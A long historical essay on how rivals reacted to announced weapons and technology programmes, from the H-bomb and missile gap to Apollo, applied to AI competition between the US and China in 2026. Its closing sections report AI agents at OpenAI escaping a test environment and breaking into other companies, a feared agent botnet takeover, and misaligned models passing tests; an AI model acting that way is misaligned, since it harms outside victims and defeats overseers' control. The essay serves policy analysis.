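Documents showing whether an American announcement changed Chinese plans for AI may stay secret for decades, but historians already have such documents for several older rivalries. They can compare what one government announced with what its rival already knew, was already building and did next. They can then judge whether the announcement changed the rival's plans or whether the programme would have had the same effect unannounced. The Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the atomic bomb, offers a comparison because the United States announced nothing until it had used the weapon.

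### The Manhattan Project and the missing papers

Scientists discovered nuclear fission, the splitting of uranium atoms, at the end of 1938 and at first published freely about it. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official American account of 1945, describes an attempt in spring 1939 to stop publication by voluntary agreement. Leading American and British physicists agreed, but Frédéric Joliot, the foremost nuclear physicist in France, refused. Publication continued for about another year, until American physicists proposed a committee to control what their journals printed.

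By then foreign scientists had learned from the open papers the most important fact, that a bomb might be possible. In February 1941 the Soviet physicist V.A. Maslov urged his country's defence minister to organise military work on atomic energy. He cited numerous recent papers, most of them published abroad, as evidence that a chain reaction could be achieved (Maslov, 1941, *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People’s Commissar of Defence of USSR*).

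In 1940 Georgy Flyorov, a young Soviet physicist, helped discover that uranium sometimes splits spontaneously, and he published the result in an American journal. In early 1942, while serving in the air force, he searched foreign journals for responses and found none. He also noticed that the leading American physicists had stopped publishing on fission. He concluded that their work had become secret because they were building a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin urging that the Soviet Union build one too.

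However, silence can have more than one explanation. Ptak, a dealer in old science books who writes about their history, points out that Americans had another reason to ignore a Soviet paper in 1940, since Stalin had signed a pact with Hitler the year before. Flyorov was right, but Soviet spies had also been sending home British reports on the feasibility of a bomb since the autumn of 1941. The government's order of September 1942 to resume uranium research therefore cannot be attributed to his letter alone.

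That research stayed small for three years. Stalin gave the bomb the highest priority, and put Lavrenti Beria, the head of the secret police, in charge, only after the United States destroyed Hiroshima in August 1945. The United States had failed to keep its project secret from Moscow, but it spent about $2 billion on the project before the Soviet Union made a comparable effort. Secrecy worked better against Germany. German physicists held by the British in England at first refused to believe the news of Hiroshima.

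### Truman's hydrogen bomb announcement

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, a copy of an American design, on 29 August 1949. On 31 January 1950, President Truman announced that American scientists would continue developing every type of atomic weapon, including the hydrogen bomb, which uses an atomic explosion to fuse light atoms and can release far more energy than an earlier atomic bomb.

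*Thermonuclear Milestones*, the most detailed history of the Soviet response, is by Goncharov, a physicist who worked on the Soviet hydrogen bomb from 1952. It draws on original documents, including papers from Russia's Presidential Archives, which show that Soviet research was well under way before Truman spoke. In September 1945, spies reported American ideas for a hydrogen bomb, and the following month the London *Times* reported that a bomb 100 times as powerful as those used on Japan was possible. Beria sent an envoy to ask the Danish physicist Niels Bohr about such a bomb. Bohr thought the idea unreal, but his answer did not convince the Soviet leaders.

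According to Goncharov's *Beginnings of the Soviet H-Bomb Program*, the most important leak came on 13 March 1948, when Klaus Fuchs, a British physicist who had worked on the Manhattan Project, gave a Soviet agent a detailed description of an American hydrogen bomb design. Soviet leaders took it as direct evidence that the United States might be making major advances, and on 10 June they ordered formal research on a hydrogen bomb. By that autumn Andrei Sakharov had thought of a different design, the "Layer Cake", which alternated layers of uranium and heavy hydrogen. His design proved more useful, because physicists in both countries eventually found that the main part of the one Fuchs had described could not work.

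Moscow therefore learned little about American research from Truman's announcement, but it came while a decision about the Soviet programme was pending. A conference in June 1949 had recommended how to organise the next stage of Soviet work, but Beria had made no new administrative decisions about it. According to Goncharov's *The Race Accelerates*, the committee in charge took up the hydrogen bomb within four days of the announcement. On 26 February the government ordered a Layer Cake bomb with a yield of one megaton, equivalent to a million tons of TNT. It wanted a test of a smaller model in June 1952 and the full bomb in 1954. A separate decree organised the production of tritium, a rare form of hydrogen that the bomb needed.

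The Nuclear Museum's *Soviet Hydrogen Bomb Program* (2014) instead attributes the high-priority programme to the successful atomic test of August 1949. That test must have helped, since it freed scientists for other work, and in December the main weapons laboratory ordered that more theorists be recruited for the hydrogen bomb. But it does not explain why Beria waited five months and then acted within days of the announcement. The announcement probably determined when the Soviet government acted, but not whether it would eventually build the bomb. Sakharov wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness.

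Truman's words also spurred American research, including a test planned for 1951, according to Goncharov's *Milestones in the History of Hydrogen Bomb Construction in the Soviet Union* (1997). While preparing the test, American scientists found the principle that made a practical hydrogen bomb possible.

Soviet scientists learned more from later American tests than from the announcement. On 1 November 1952 the United States exploded a hydrogen device with a yield of ten megatons, and a month later Beria told his scientists to "marshal every effort" to finish their own. Their device, the Layer Cake, produced about 400 kilotons in August 1953, but they could not see how to make it much more powerful. They had considered a two-stage bomb, in which one explosion compresses the fuel for another, but seriously doubted it would work. After the American test of 1 March 1954, Goncharov writes, it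 was clear that an effective method existed. Since they had ruled out the alternatives, it had to be a two-stage bomb. They found the mechanism within weeks and tested it successfully in November 1955.

This resembles Song and Zhao's model, in which news of a rival's success keeps a discouraged researcher from giving up. The Americans had not published their method, so the Soviet scientists had to work it out themselves, but knowing that an answer existed changed where and how hard they looked.

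### Khrushchev's missiles

On 26 August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. In October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Both achievements were real, but Nikita Khrushchev then claimed much more. He boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and in February 1959 he announced that mass production had begun. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, when his son asked why he exaggerated, Khrushchev replied that the number of missiles mattered less than Americans' belief in Soviet power.

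The claims contributed to American fears of a "missile gap". CIA analysts accepted in June 1959 that mass production had started, according to an agency history reprinted in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*. The table compares the forecasts that American intelligence agencies approved in February 1960 with the number of Soviet ICBM launchers that later analysis found.

| Date | Forecast | Actual number |
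|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 35 | 4 |
| Mid-1961 | 140–200 | 4 |
| Mid-1962 | 250–350 | 38 |
| Mid-1963 | 350–450 | 91 |

Analysts made this error mainly because the Soviet Union kept testing its first ICBM, and they assumed it would deploy what it tested. The tests were the strongest evidence they had, and mattered more than Khrushchev's boasts. But the missile was large and hard to handle, and its fuel could not stay in the tank for long, so the Soviet government decided to build very few. The agencies' own interests also affected their estimates. In August 1960 the Air Force, which stood to gain the most from a large Soviet threat, predicted 700 missiles by mid-1963. The CIA predicted 400, and the Army and Navy 200.

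The American reaction had also begun before most of the boasts. After the launches of 1957, the United States started or accelerated about a dozen strategic attack programmes at once, along with new science studies and financial aid for college students. Its first ICBM was operational by September 1959, so engineers must have been working on it well before Sputnik. Khrushchev's later claims helped sustain the alarm into the 1960 election, when John F. Kennedy used the missile gap against the Eisenhower administration.

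Checking the claims was also dangerous. On 1 May 1960 the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane that was looking for missile sites, and a summit in Paris collapsed two weeks later. Satellites were safer, and the first successful one, in August 1960, returned more usable photographs than all 24 U-2 flights over the Soviet Union combined. In 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the United States and Britain, called the missile gap a hoax. That September American intelligence agencies sharply reduced their estimates of Soviet missile numbers.

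Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, had reached the same conclusion months earlier. He recalled in a WGBH interview (*Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise*) that he and his deputy needed only three or four weeks in office to find that the gap was in America's favour. The United States nevertheless kept building, and by 1967 it had more than 1,000 ICBMs. In a speech, McNamara (1967) explained that the government had prepared for what the Soviet Union could build because it could not be sure of Soviet plans. With better information, he said, the United States would not have needed such a large arsenal.

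The bluff therefore left the Soviet Union facing a larger American force than it might have faced otherwise. According to an American estimate published by the State Department, the Soviet Union had 205–235 operational ICBM launchers in mid-1964. Khrushchev's successors had to build the missiles he had claimed to have, and by then the United States had many more.

### Japan's Fifth Generation computers

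In October 1981 Japanese officials and researchers presented plans for a "fifth generation" of computers at an international conference in Tokyo. They wanted machines that could reason with stored knowledge, understand speech and translate languages. The project began in April 1982 and was to last ten years. Japan had nothing to demonstrate yet, and it invited foreign researchers to take part.

Other governments mostly treated the plan as a challenge. British delegates returned from Tokyo and pressed for a national response, and in 1983 Britain launched the Alvey Programme. It was to spend £350 million over five years, £200 million of it from the government. The same year, the American military research agency DARPA began its Strategic Computing Initiative, which spent about $1 billion over the following decade. A group of American computer and chip companies also set up a joint research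 company. In 1984 the European Community started ESPRIT, a five-year programme worth about 1.5 billion European currency units, with industry paying half.

These programmes also had other causes. Japanese companies had been taking memory-chip sales from American ones, so Japan's plan confirmed an existing fear. European officials and the largest electronics companies had discussed joint research before the Japanese project started. Computer scientists who wanted more funding also had a reason to make the plan sound formidable. In 1983 Edward Feigenbaum, an AI researcher at Stanford University, and the writer Pamela McCorduck published a popular book that urged the United States to respond.

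Even so, the announcement influenced the British programme quite directly, since the campaign for that programme began with the Tokyo conference. The announcement also gave DARPA a persuasive argument for work that the agency had its own military reasons to want. Both effects came from the announcement itself, because Japan had not yet built any of the planned machines.

The Japanese project ended in 1992 after spending more than $400 million. It produced experimental computers that ran many operations in parallel, but they were not a commercial success, partly because ordinary computers had improved so quickly. DARPA alone had spent more than twice as much on its own programme, which the Japanese project had helped to justify. Japan had sincerely expected to achieve what it announced, and its competitors responded before anyone could tell whether the goal was realistic.

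### Reagan's missile defence speech

On 23 March 1983 President Reagan proposed a defence that could destroy Soviet missiles before they reached American soil. The research programme that followed was the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), or "Star Wars". Some Americans credit it with helping to win the Cold War by confronting the Soviet Union with a technological contest it could not afford. Physics Today's *The Strategic Offense Initiative* observes that writers on SDI have relied almost exclusively on American sources. Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* uses Soviet sources, mainly the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a senior adviser on the defence industry to the Communist Party leadership.

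Soviet leaders condemned the speech immediately but did little about it at first. The commission that supervised the arms industry planned about 20 meetings for the third quarter of 1983, none concerning the American plan. A group of experts led by the physicist Evgeny Velikhov concluded that prototypes of beam weapons were unlikely before about 2000. In November 1984 the government approved an aircraft-launched anti-satellite rocket, but it was copying a different American weapon, which the United States had tested for the second time two weeks earlier.

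The main response came on 15 July 1985, 28 months after the speech, when the Soviet government approved two huge research programmes on missile defence and space weapons. On paper they were comparable to SDI. But Podvig found that most of the projects already existed, some since the 1970s. The arms industry had added almost every Soviet satellite and launch vehicle, and even the Mir space station, probably to secure more reliable funding. One project, a space laser called Skif that was begun in 1976, did speed up. Its builders hurried to launch a mock-up, which failed to reach orbit in May 1987, and by September they had stopped work on the next spacecraft.

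By then the Soviet Union had found cheaper ways to respond to SDI. After the Reykjavik summit of October 1986, its leaders asked for ways to defeat a missile defence instead of copying it. Engineers proposed faster-burning engines, decoys, missiles that rotated so that a laser could not heat one spot, and weapons to attack the defence's satellites. Most of these ideas used proven technology. The government approved plans in 1987 but never put the missile countermeasures into service. Knowing these countermeasures were available gave Soviet leaders the confidence to reduce their nuclear forces and drop their objections to SDI.

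Podvig found no evidence that SDI, or the Soviet response to it, substantially increased the burden of Soviet military spending. This is strong evidence against the view that Reagan's announcement exhausted the Soviet economy. But SDI made negotiations harder and strengthened officials who benefited from the arms race. Podvig thinks that if talks had failed, the two countries would have begun a new round of the arms race even if the American technology had never worked. Diplomacy helped keep the Soviet response small, so this case does not show that such announcements are harmless.

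### What the statements changed

In all four public cases the rival already had related work under way, but the statements did not all have the same effect.

| Statement | Rival's earlier work | Main response | Probable effect of the statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truman, 1950 | Hydrogen bomb research, formal since 1948 | Decree after 26 days | Brought the decision forward |
| Khrushchev, 1957–1959 | American ICBMs in development | About a dozen programmes started or accelerated after the 1957 launches | Prolonged the alarm |
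| Japan, 1981 | Computer research and plans for cooperation | New programmes in 1983 and 1984 | Helped to start or justify them |
| Reagan, 1983 | Missile defences and space weapons | Two programmes after 28 months | Helped industry win approval for existing projects |

The Soviet Union responded to Truman's announcement in less than a month but took more than two years to respond to Reagan's. In 1950 it already had a design, a team and a set of recommendations waiting for approval. In 1983 neither country knew what SDI would include, and the United States did not formally establish the programme until the following year. A rival with a plan ready can respond faster, and several Chinese AI companies, including Zhipu, had such plans by the autumn of 2026. Beijing could therefore respond to an American announcement by supporting work already under way.

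The largest or fastest reactions often followed a demonstration. Stalin made the atomic bomb his highest priority after Hiroshima, the United States expanded its weapons programmes after Sputnik, and Soviet physicists solved the problem of the two-stage bomb after the American test of March 1954. In each case the rival saw something that could not have been faked. The closest equivalents in AI are models that outsiders can test and measurements like METR's, which are harder to dismiss than a target date. Japan's project is the main exception. It suggests that a plan alone can also provoke a large response if the country announcing it has recently succeeded in a related industry, and American AI companies have that kind of record.

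In several of these cases, people used the rival's programme to seek money for their own projects. The American Air Force, the Soviet arms industry and Western computer scientists could all point to a foreign effort. Official justifications are therefore unreliable evidence. A budget request that cites a foreign announcement shows that the announcement was useful to the applicant, who may have wanted the same project for years. Historians of SDI can check this because they know when each Soviet project began. For AI, similar evidence would be a Chinese programme's start date, its budget before and after an American announcement, and any change in its deadline.

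Khrushchev's bluff worked for about four years because the Soviet Union had a real missile and its secrecy made his claims hard to check. The United States responded to the exaggeration by building real weapons, and kept building them after learning the truth. An AI company that exaggerates its progress could have the same effect on a foreign government. The company might even lose less than Khrushchev did, because it could use the claim to raise money while its country faced the stronger rival.

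Secrecy has hidden how a technology works more reliably than it has hidden that someone is working on it. Flyorov could infer a bomb project from missing papers because he knew who should have been writing them. Chinese researchers know the leading American AI scientists equally well, and would notice if those scientists or their companies stopped publishing. But the Soviet effort stayed small until Hiroshima, which suggests that a rival may do much less about a programme it only suspects. This is the best historical argument for silence by an AI company that wants to avoid provoking a race, but it is weak because the Soviet Union was fighting for its survival for most of that period and had little to spare for an uncertain weapon.

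### How far the comparison goes

Five cases, or six with Apollo and its public deadline, are too few to establish a general rule. They are also famous, mostly because something dramatic followed. Historians write much less about announcements that no rival answered, so well-known cases make announcements seem to matter more often than they do. The evidence for the cases is also uneven. Goncharov was a participant with reason to be proud of Soviet science, and much of what Podvig found comes from the files of a single official.

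Most of these were government programmes. Truman, Khrushchev and Reagan could speak for their states and direct their states' money, which no AI company can do. An AI company's announcement may also be meant to impress investors, a possibility Moscow did not have to consider when Truman announced a weapon. Japan's project is a closer match because it concerned a civilian technology and depended on private companies, but a ministry led it.

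Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, compares the present to the years between 1945 and 1949, when only the United States had the atomic bomb. He suggests that a fearful China might strike first, for example by taking control of the Taiwan Strait. He calls the analogy "admittedly imperfect". One difference is that the American monopoly lasted four years, while Ferguson cites Anthropic's estimate that others would match its Mythos model within six to 18 months. A rival that expects to catch up that soon has less reason to take such a risk, unless it believes that the leader will use those months to gain a lead it cannot close.

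That belief depends on AI speeding up its own development, which none of the five older technologies could do. Hydrogen bombs and ICBMs did not help engineers build better ones. The Soviet Union tested a two-stage bomb three years after the United States and was not permanently behind. It could also take 28 months to respond to Reagan, discover that much of its first response was unnecessary, and choose a cheaper one. If AI research does begin to accelerate itself, a government that waited that long might fall much further behind. Officials who expect this have more reason to respond before they know whether an announcement is true.

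## The Moon race: a public deadline and its costs

The Soviet Union took 28 months to answer Reagan's speech, and even longer to answer President Kennedy's deadline for a Moon landing, the best-known public deadline of the Cold War. On 25 May 1961, Kennedy's *Special Message to the Congress on Urgent National Needs* (1961) proposed landing a man on the Moon and returning him safely to Earth "before this decade is out". Both countries lost crew members in 1967 while testing spacecraft for their lunar programmes. Historians can therefore study this case from the rival's first reaction through to a possible loss of safety.

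### Why Moscow waited three years

Kennedy's main reason was rivalry. Six weeks earlier the Soviet Union had put the first human, Yuri Gagarin, into orbit, and Kennedy described space as part of a worldwide battle "between freedom and tyranny". He also told Congress that the effort was "not merely a race", and that the United States was taking an extra risk by acting in full view of the world (Universe Today's *Kennedy's Moon Shot Speech to Congress*). Committing the country so publicly was an example of what Fearon calls tying hands.

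The Soviet Union had no lunar programme for Kennedy to answer. According to The Space Review's *The Moon in the crosshairs*, the CIA had told him it didn't know whether the Soviet Union was heading for the Moon. Soviet newspapers gave his speech little space. Sergei Korolev, the country's leading spacecraft designer, apparently did not notice it, and Nikita Khrushchev did not think Kennedy was serious.

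Soviet officials began to take Apollo, the American lunar programme, seriously in 1963, partly because of news reports about NASA's progress (Siddiqi, 2004, *A secret uncovered*). Korolev was already developing a giant rocket, the N1, but the military had never settled on a use for it. In June he told Khrushchev that a landing would cost 10 to 12 billion roubles. Khrushchev, who was facing an agricultural crisis and heavy spending on missiles, said he would think about it. In July Korolev formally proposed a landing as the rocket's main purpose. *Challenge to Apollo* (Siddiqi, 2000) concludes that Korolev wanted both to compete with Apollo and to save the N1.

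Khrushchev gave his verbal approval in March 1964, but little happened. In May Korolev drafted a letter complaining that the Ministry of Defence had cut that year's budget for building the N1 launch site from 11 million roubles to 4 million. Three days later an American rocket put a dummy Apollo spacecraft into orbit. On 3 August, more than three years after Kennedy's speech, a secret decree committed the Soviet Union to landing cosmonauts on the Moon in 1967 or 1968.

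Khrushchev's son Sergei, then a rocket engineer, told Siddiqi that his father had wanted to be ahead of the Americans "but for free", and that he agreed to go to the Moon after the chief designers said they could do it for much less than Apollo. American hardware and a designer who needed a mission for his rocket did more to persuade Khrushchev than Kennedy's speech, which had not changed his mind.

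Kennedy's deadline may still have affected the Soviet plan. In 2000 Siddiqi thought that it mattered far less to Moscow than the fiftieth anniversary of the Russian Revolution, in 1967. Four years later, after finding a draft of the decree in a Moscow archive, he judged that Apollo's well-publicised target had clearly influenced the Soviet dates, which would have given Moscow a lead of about two years. Kennedy had given his engineers more than eight years, while Korolev's had four at most. The decree also set aside only about 1.2 billion roubles for lunar work, roughly a tenth of the sum Korolev had mentioned to Khrushchev. Siddiqi suspects that the designers played down the costs to get approval. A rival that starts late and still means to win has to save time, and testing is an obvious thing to cut.

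Meanwhile, American officials assumed they were in a race. In April 1963 the head of the CIA's estimates board reported no evidence of a Soviet landing programme, but put the chance that Moscow would compete at better than even. The analyst Sayre Stevens wrote two reports, in 1963 and 1964, doubting that the Soviet Union was racing, and the agency published neither. Stevens suspected that a senior official, Albert Wheelon, wanted to protect NASA's case for Apollo. Wheelon did not remember intervening, but told The Space Review that he would have wanted to be sure before issuing an estimate that could change national policy. His caution was reasonable because the evidence was thin, but the CIA was willing to publish a guess that the Soviet Union would race, which was no better founded than Stevens's doubts.

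### An offer to go together

On 20 September 1963 Kennedy proposed at the United Nations that the United States and the Soviet Union send a joint expedition to the Moon. He had suggested cooperation before, including privately to Khrushchev in Vienna, less than two weeks after announcing his deadline. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *How the US and the Soviet Union Made Unsuccessful Attempts to Collaborate* (2025), Khrushchev reportedly said no, then "Why not?", and then that disarmament had to come first.

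Soviet diplomats seemed pleased with the speech, and Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko called it "very good" (Smith, 1963, *Russ praise president's U.N. speech*). Moscow made no formal reply. The Soviet military strongly opposed any large joint project because it would have exposed rocket and missile secrets. Some historians think Khrushchev saw the offer as a ploy to open up Soviet society.

Khrushchev's son Sergei, however, recalled that his father was coming round to cooperation that autumn and argued that Soviet secrets would not stay secret forever. Siddiqi thinks the cost of a landing was part of the reason. On 1 November Khrushchev told reporters that he was giving the proposal "due attention". Three weeks later Kennedy was assassinated. The new president, Lyndon Johnson, was much less interested in a joint landing, and Khrushchev dropped the subject. Nobody can know whether Kennedy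 and Khrushchev would have reached an agreement.

The offer also made the deadline less credible. According to Aviation Week's *From The Archives*, most observers in 1963 took it as a sign that the United States could not reach the Moon by 1970 or no longer wanted to pay for the attempt. Khrushchev may have drawn the same conclusion. A leader who has staked his country's prestige on winning can still propose cooperation, but his rival may then see less need to race or to accept the offer.

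### Apollo 1

On 27 January 1967 a fire killed three astronauts in their spacecraft on the launch pad, during a rehearsal for a flight that NASA had planned for the following month. NASA's *Findings, Determinations And Recommendations* lists the review board's 11 findings. The cabin contained pure oxygen at slightly above atmospheric pressure and a lot of flammable material. An electrical arc probably started the fire, although the board never identified the exact source. The pressure inside kept the crew from opening the inner hatch. Nobody had classed the test as hazardous, so there were no procedures for a cabin fire, and the fire, rescue and medical teams were not there.

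None of the 11 findings lists schedule pressure as a cause, but several describe late or unfinished work. NASA issued 209 pages of changes to the test procedure the evening before the test and four more the next morning. The board concluded that the changes had not contributed to the accident but came too late for the test team to learn them properly. The contractor, North American Aviation, delivered the spacecraft with 113 significant engineering orders not yet carried out.

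The board's silence about the schedule is only weak evidence that the schedule was harmless. Frank Borman, an astronaut who served on the board, told a U.S. Senate committee that he did not think the board had examined the programme's management in depth. Floyd Thompson, the board's chairman, said that the board had examined management only where it affected the matters under review.

People inside the programme did blame haste. Eugene Kranz, a flight director, told his team after the fire that they had been "too gung-ho about the schedule" and had shut out the problems they saw every day. He repeated the speech in *NASA Exploration Plans*, his testimony to a Senate subcommittee (Kranz, 2019). Five days after the fire, George Low, a senior NASA manager in Houston, restricted tests that used concentrated oxygen, but he allowed exceptions for "urgent programmatic schedules" if the centre's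 director approved them (Apollo Explorer).

The deadline had also changed how NASA tested its equipment. In October 1963 George Mueller, the head of crewed spaceflight, replaced step-by-step trials with "all-up" testing, in which complete systems flew together from the start. Invention & Technology's *Fire In The Cockpit!* reports that some of his staff thought the Apollo spacecraft was too complex for this. But all-up testing does not explain why the oxygen-filled cabin contained so much flammable material. The Senate committee that reviewed the accident blamed overconfidence and complacency after a long run of successes (NASA's *Apollo 204 Review Board Summary* (1968)).

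The intermediate dates were not rigid either. North American's missed deadlines had forced NASA to reschedule the whole programme before the fire, according to American Spacecraft's *The Fire That Seared the Spaceport*. Schedule pressure probably made the work sloppier and the warnings easier to ignore, but it is harder to show that a programme with no public deadline would have avoided the fire.

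### Soyuz 1

Three months later the Soviet Union launched Vladimir Komarov on the first crewed flight of its new Soyuz spacecraft. The plan was for a second Soyuz to dock with his the next day, and for two of its three cosmonauts to cross over to his ship. The three uncrewed test flights had all failed:

| Uncrewed test | What happened |
|---|---|
| November 1966 | The spacecraft pointed the wrong way during re-entry and was lost |
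| December 1966 | An explosion after an aborted launch wrecked the launch pad |
| February 1967 | The spacecraft sank in a lake with a hole in its heat shield |

Most of the designers nevertheless recommended going straight to a crewed flight, as The Space Review's *Fifty years later* recounts. At least three senior people objected at various meetings, and the majority overruled them.

Komarov's ship developed problems in orbit, and the second launch never took place. On his return, the small parachute could not pull the main one out of its container. The reserve parachute then tangled with the small one, and the capsule hit the ground at 144 km/h.

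The official investigation concluded that a difference in pressure had squeezed the container and jammed the parachute. The three earlier launch attempts could not have revealed this fault, because one spacecraft never came down by parachute, another never left the ground, and the hole in the third let the pressure equalise. At least four drop tests had also missed it. Some engineers privately believed that factory workers had left the inside of the container rough and sticky. Under either explanation, one more uncrewed flight with an intact spacecraft would have had a good chance of exposing the fault. If the second Soyuz had flown, its crew would almost certainly have died too (The Space Review).

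The evidence of political pressure is mostly indirect. No cosmonaut had flown for two years, while NASA had completed ten Gemini missions, several with dockings and spacewalks. May Day was a week away, and the revolution's fiftieth anniversary was that autumn. Vasily Mishin, who had taken over the design bureau after Korolev died, said in 1990 that officials had never let his engineers work in peace. But he denied that the pressure caused the accident, saying that no supervisor would have approved the flight without being certain of his own system. Mishin had his own reputation to protect, but both statements can be true, because a supervisor under pressure may feel certain too easily.

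*Starman*, a book that relies on a former KGB officer, gives a more dramatic version. It claims that Gagarin warned of the spacecraft's faults in a memo that officials suppressed, and that Leonid Brezhnev, who had replaced Khrushchev, ordered the docking as a spectacle. Siddiqi replied that the docking plan dated from 1965 (Gizmodo's *What Really Happened to Cosmonaut Vladimir Komarov*) and that no reliable evidence shows Gagarin complaining about the Soyuz (BBVA OpenMind's *The Hero of Soyuz 1*). The book's authors defended their source in SpaceNews and insisted that political pressure had pushed the engineering too far and too fast. Historians who reject their story still accept much of that conclusion about political pressure.

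### Apollo 8

In December 1968 Apollo 8 took three astronauts around the Moon, the first crewed flight beyond low Earth orbit. NASA had planned to keep the mission near Earth and changed the plan only that August. Borman, the mission's commander, wrote 20 years later that his superior, Deke Slayton, had told him the CIA had just learned of a Soviet plan to fly around the Moon before the end of the year. In October 1968 a CIA official also claimed credit, reporting that the agency's intelligence had made Apollo 8's flight around the Moon likely.

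The Space Review's *Artemis 2, Apollo 8, and the problem with history* finds little support for this. The lunar module, the craft that would land on the Moon, was delayed until March 1969, so Low proposed a flight around the Moon without it to keep the rest of the programme on schedule. Neither NASA's official records of the decision nor Low's diary mention Soviet plans, although he could have freely cited the Soviet test flights that newspapers had reported. The Space Review's *The Moon in the crosshairs (part 3)* points out that Slayton's own memoir doesn't mention Soviet plans either. In April, the CIA had estimated that a crewed Soviet flight around the Moon was more likely in 1969 than in 1968.

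If the schedule drove the decision, Apollo 8 is the clearest case in which Kennedy's deadline led NASA to take a greater risk. But NASA kept one safeguard. Its administrator, James Webb, withheld final approval until Apollo 7 had tested the spacecraft in Earth orbit in October.

The mission's success does not prove that the risk was small. In 1964 Korolev put three men in a spacecraft adapted from a one-man design, although some of his engineers thought it unsafe, and the crew came back alive. The 1965 spacewalk also succeeded, without a fully successful test flight beforehand. Mishin's planners hoped for the same luck with Soyuz.

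### The date, the rival and the unfamiliar machine

The Soviet accident helps separate the effect of a public deadline from that of rivalry, because Moscow had announced no date. Its lunar decree was secret, and about six weeks before Komarov's flight the general in charge of cosmonaut training told Warsaw Radio that the programme was not tied to a particular date. Even without a public deadline, Soviet planners took an extreme risk, because American successes and approaching anniversaries gave them reason enough to hurry.

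Inexperience contributed to both accidents. Soyuz was far more complex than earlier Soviet spacecraft, and even the engineers who opposed the launch never suspected the parachutes. NASA's past success with pure oxygen had hidden its danger. Either accident could have happened in a slower programme, but there would have been more chances to find the faults first.

Publicity had some benefits for safety. NASA had to explain the fire in open hearings and publish its investigators' findings, whereas the Soviet commission took more than a year to report. Its engineers circulated a rival explanation in private. The wording of Kennedy's goal also helped, because a landing that killed the crew would not have met it. OpenAI's target for March 2028 specifies a capability and a date but no safety condition.

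Both countries stopped to redesign their spacecraft. NASA reviewed the entire Apollo programme (NASA, 1968) and launched no crew for about 20 months, but it still landed astronauts on the Moon in July 1969, five months before the deadline. The Soyuz redesign took 18 months, which ended any Soviet hope of winning, according to Benningfield (2017). All four N1 rocket launches then failed, and the Soviet Union cancelled the project in 1974.

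The people who died in 1967 were crew members who had volunteered for dangerous work, and their deaths put nobody else at risk. A self-improving AI that escaped human control could harm people who had never agreed to the risk. Engineers could also ground a spacecraft while they looked for the fault. Developers can still pause AI training today, as OpenAI did in 2026, but they might not be able to if an AI system were already building its successors without them. They also might not realize they needed to pause, because a misaligned model could pass its tests, whereas a fire or a crash was obvious.

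## Announcements that could lower the pressure

Kennedy publicly offered to share the trip to the Moon more than two years after he announced his deadline for getting there. American AI companies offered restraint much sooner after boasting. In June 2026, Anthropic reported how fast it was automating its research and, in the same post, described the circumstances in which it would slow down. A rival that believes such an offer has less reason to race, but the 2026 offers were conditional.

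### Anthropic's conditional pause

In its June post, Anthropic wrote that if the other leading companies verifiably slowed down, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" as well. Developers would also need systems to verify that others around the world had stopped or slowed, and to prevent a bad actor from using the pause to get ahead in secret. Anthropic added that a meaningful pause would take several well-funded developers in more than one country, who would have to agree on what triggers the pause, what ends it and who adjudicates.

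No such systems existed in June, and "expect" is weaker than a promise. The offer also depends on Beijing, since the governance centre at Fudan University concluded that both the United States and China would have to take part. If every company made the same offer, each could wait indefinitely for the others. Even so, such an offer can help in a trust dilemma by giving the rival some reason to expect restraint.

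Outlook Business reports that Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, reacted fairly favourably and thought the proposal less far-fetched than it would have seemed even recently. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher quoted by Willison (2026), was more critical. He argued that the company with the best model could slow self-improvement without verifying anything, by refusing to use that model for frontier research while letting everyone else use it. Anthropic was doing the opposite. Howard's plan would not stop progress, because a competitor could use the leader's model to overtake the leader, but he had identified a sacrifice that a leader could make alone.

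### The petition and Amodei's plan

On 28 July employees of leading AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories that day, including Amodei, and the total later reached 1,386. According to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, the signatories wanted the tools in case a slowdown ever became necessary. None of them promised to slow down. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who now runs a competitor, commented that pacing would work only if it was international, and that a bad version could make things worse.

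OpenAI endorsed the effort as a company. It said in a statement that AI development might one day accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*). A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into at least two other companies. Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

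The petition could also alarm a rival, because it opens with the statement that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. A reader in Beijing therefore learned from more than a thousand insiders both that they want a way to slow down and that automation might be close.

In September, Amodei (2026) went further and proposed a plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. His second was that the agents that escaped at OpenAI had behaved in ways that could be catastrophic in a stronger system. He worried that within six to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

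His plan has three steps, which need not happen in order:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult and would need government support.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

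Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei stressed that pacing did not mean halting training. He thought a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or act on their own. He argued that an extra year or two of alignment research could now greatly reduce the danger.

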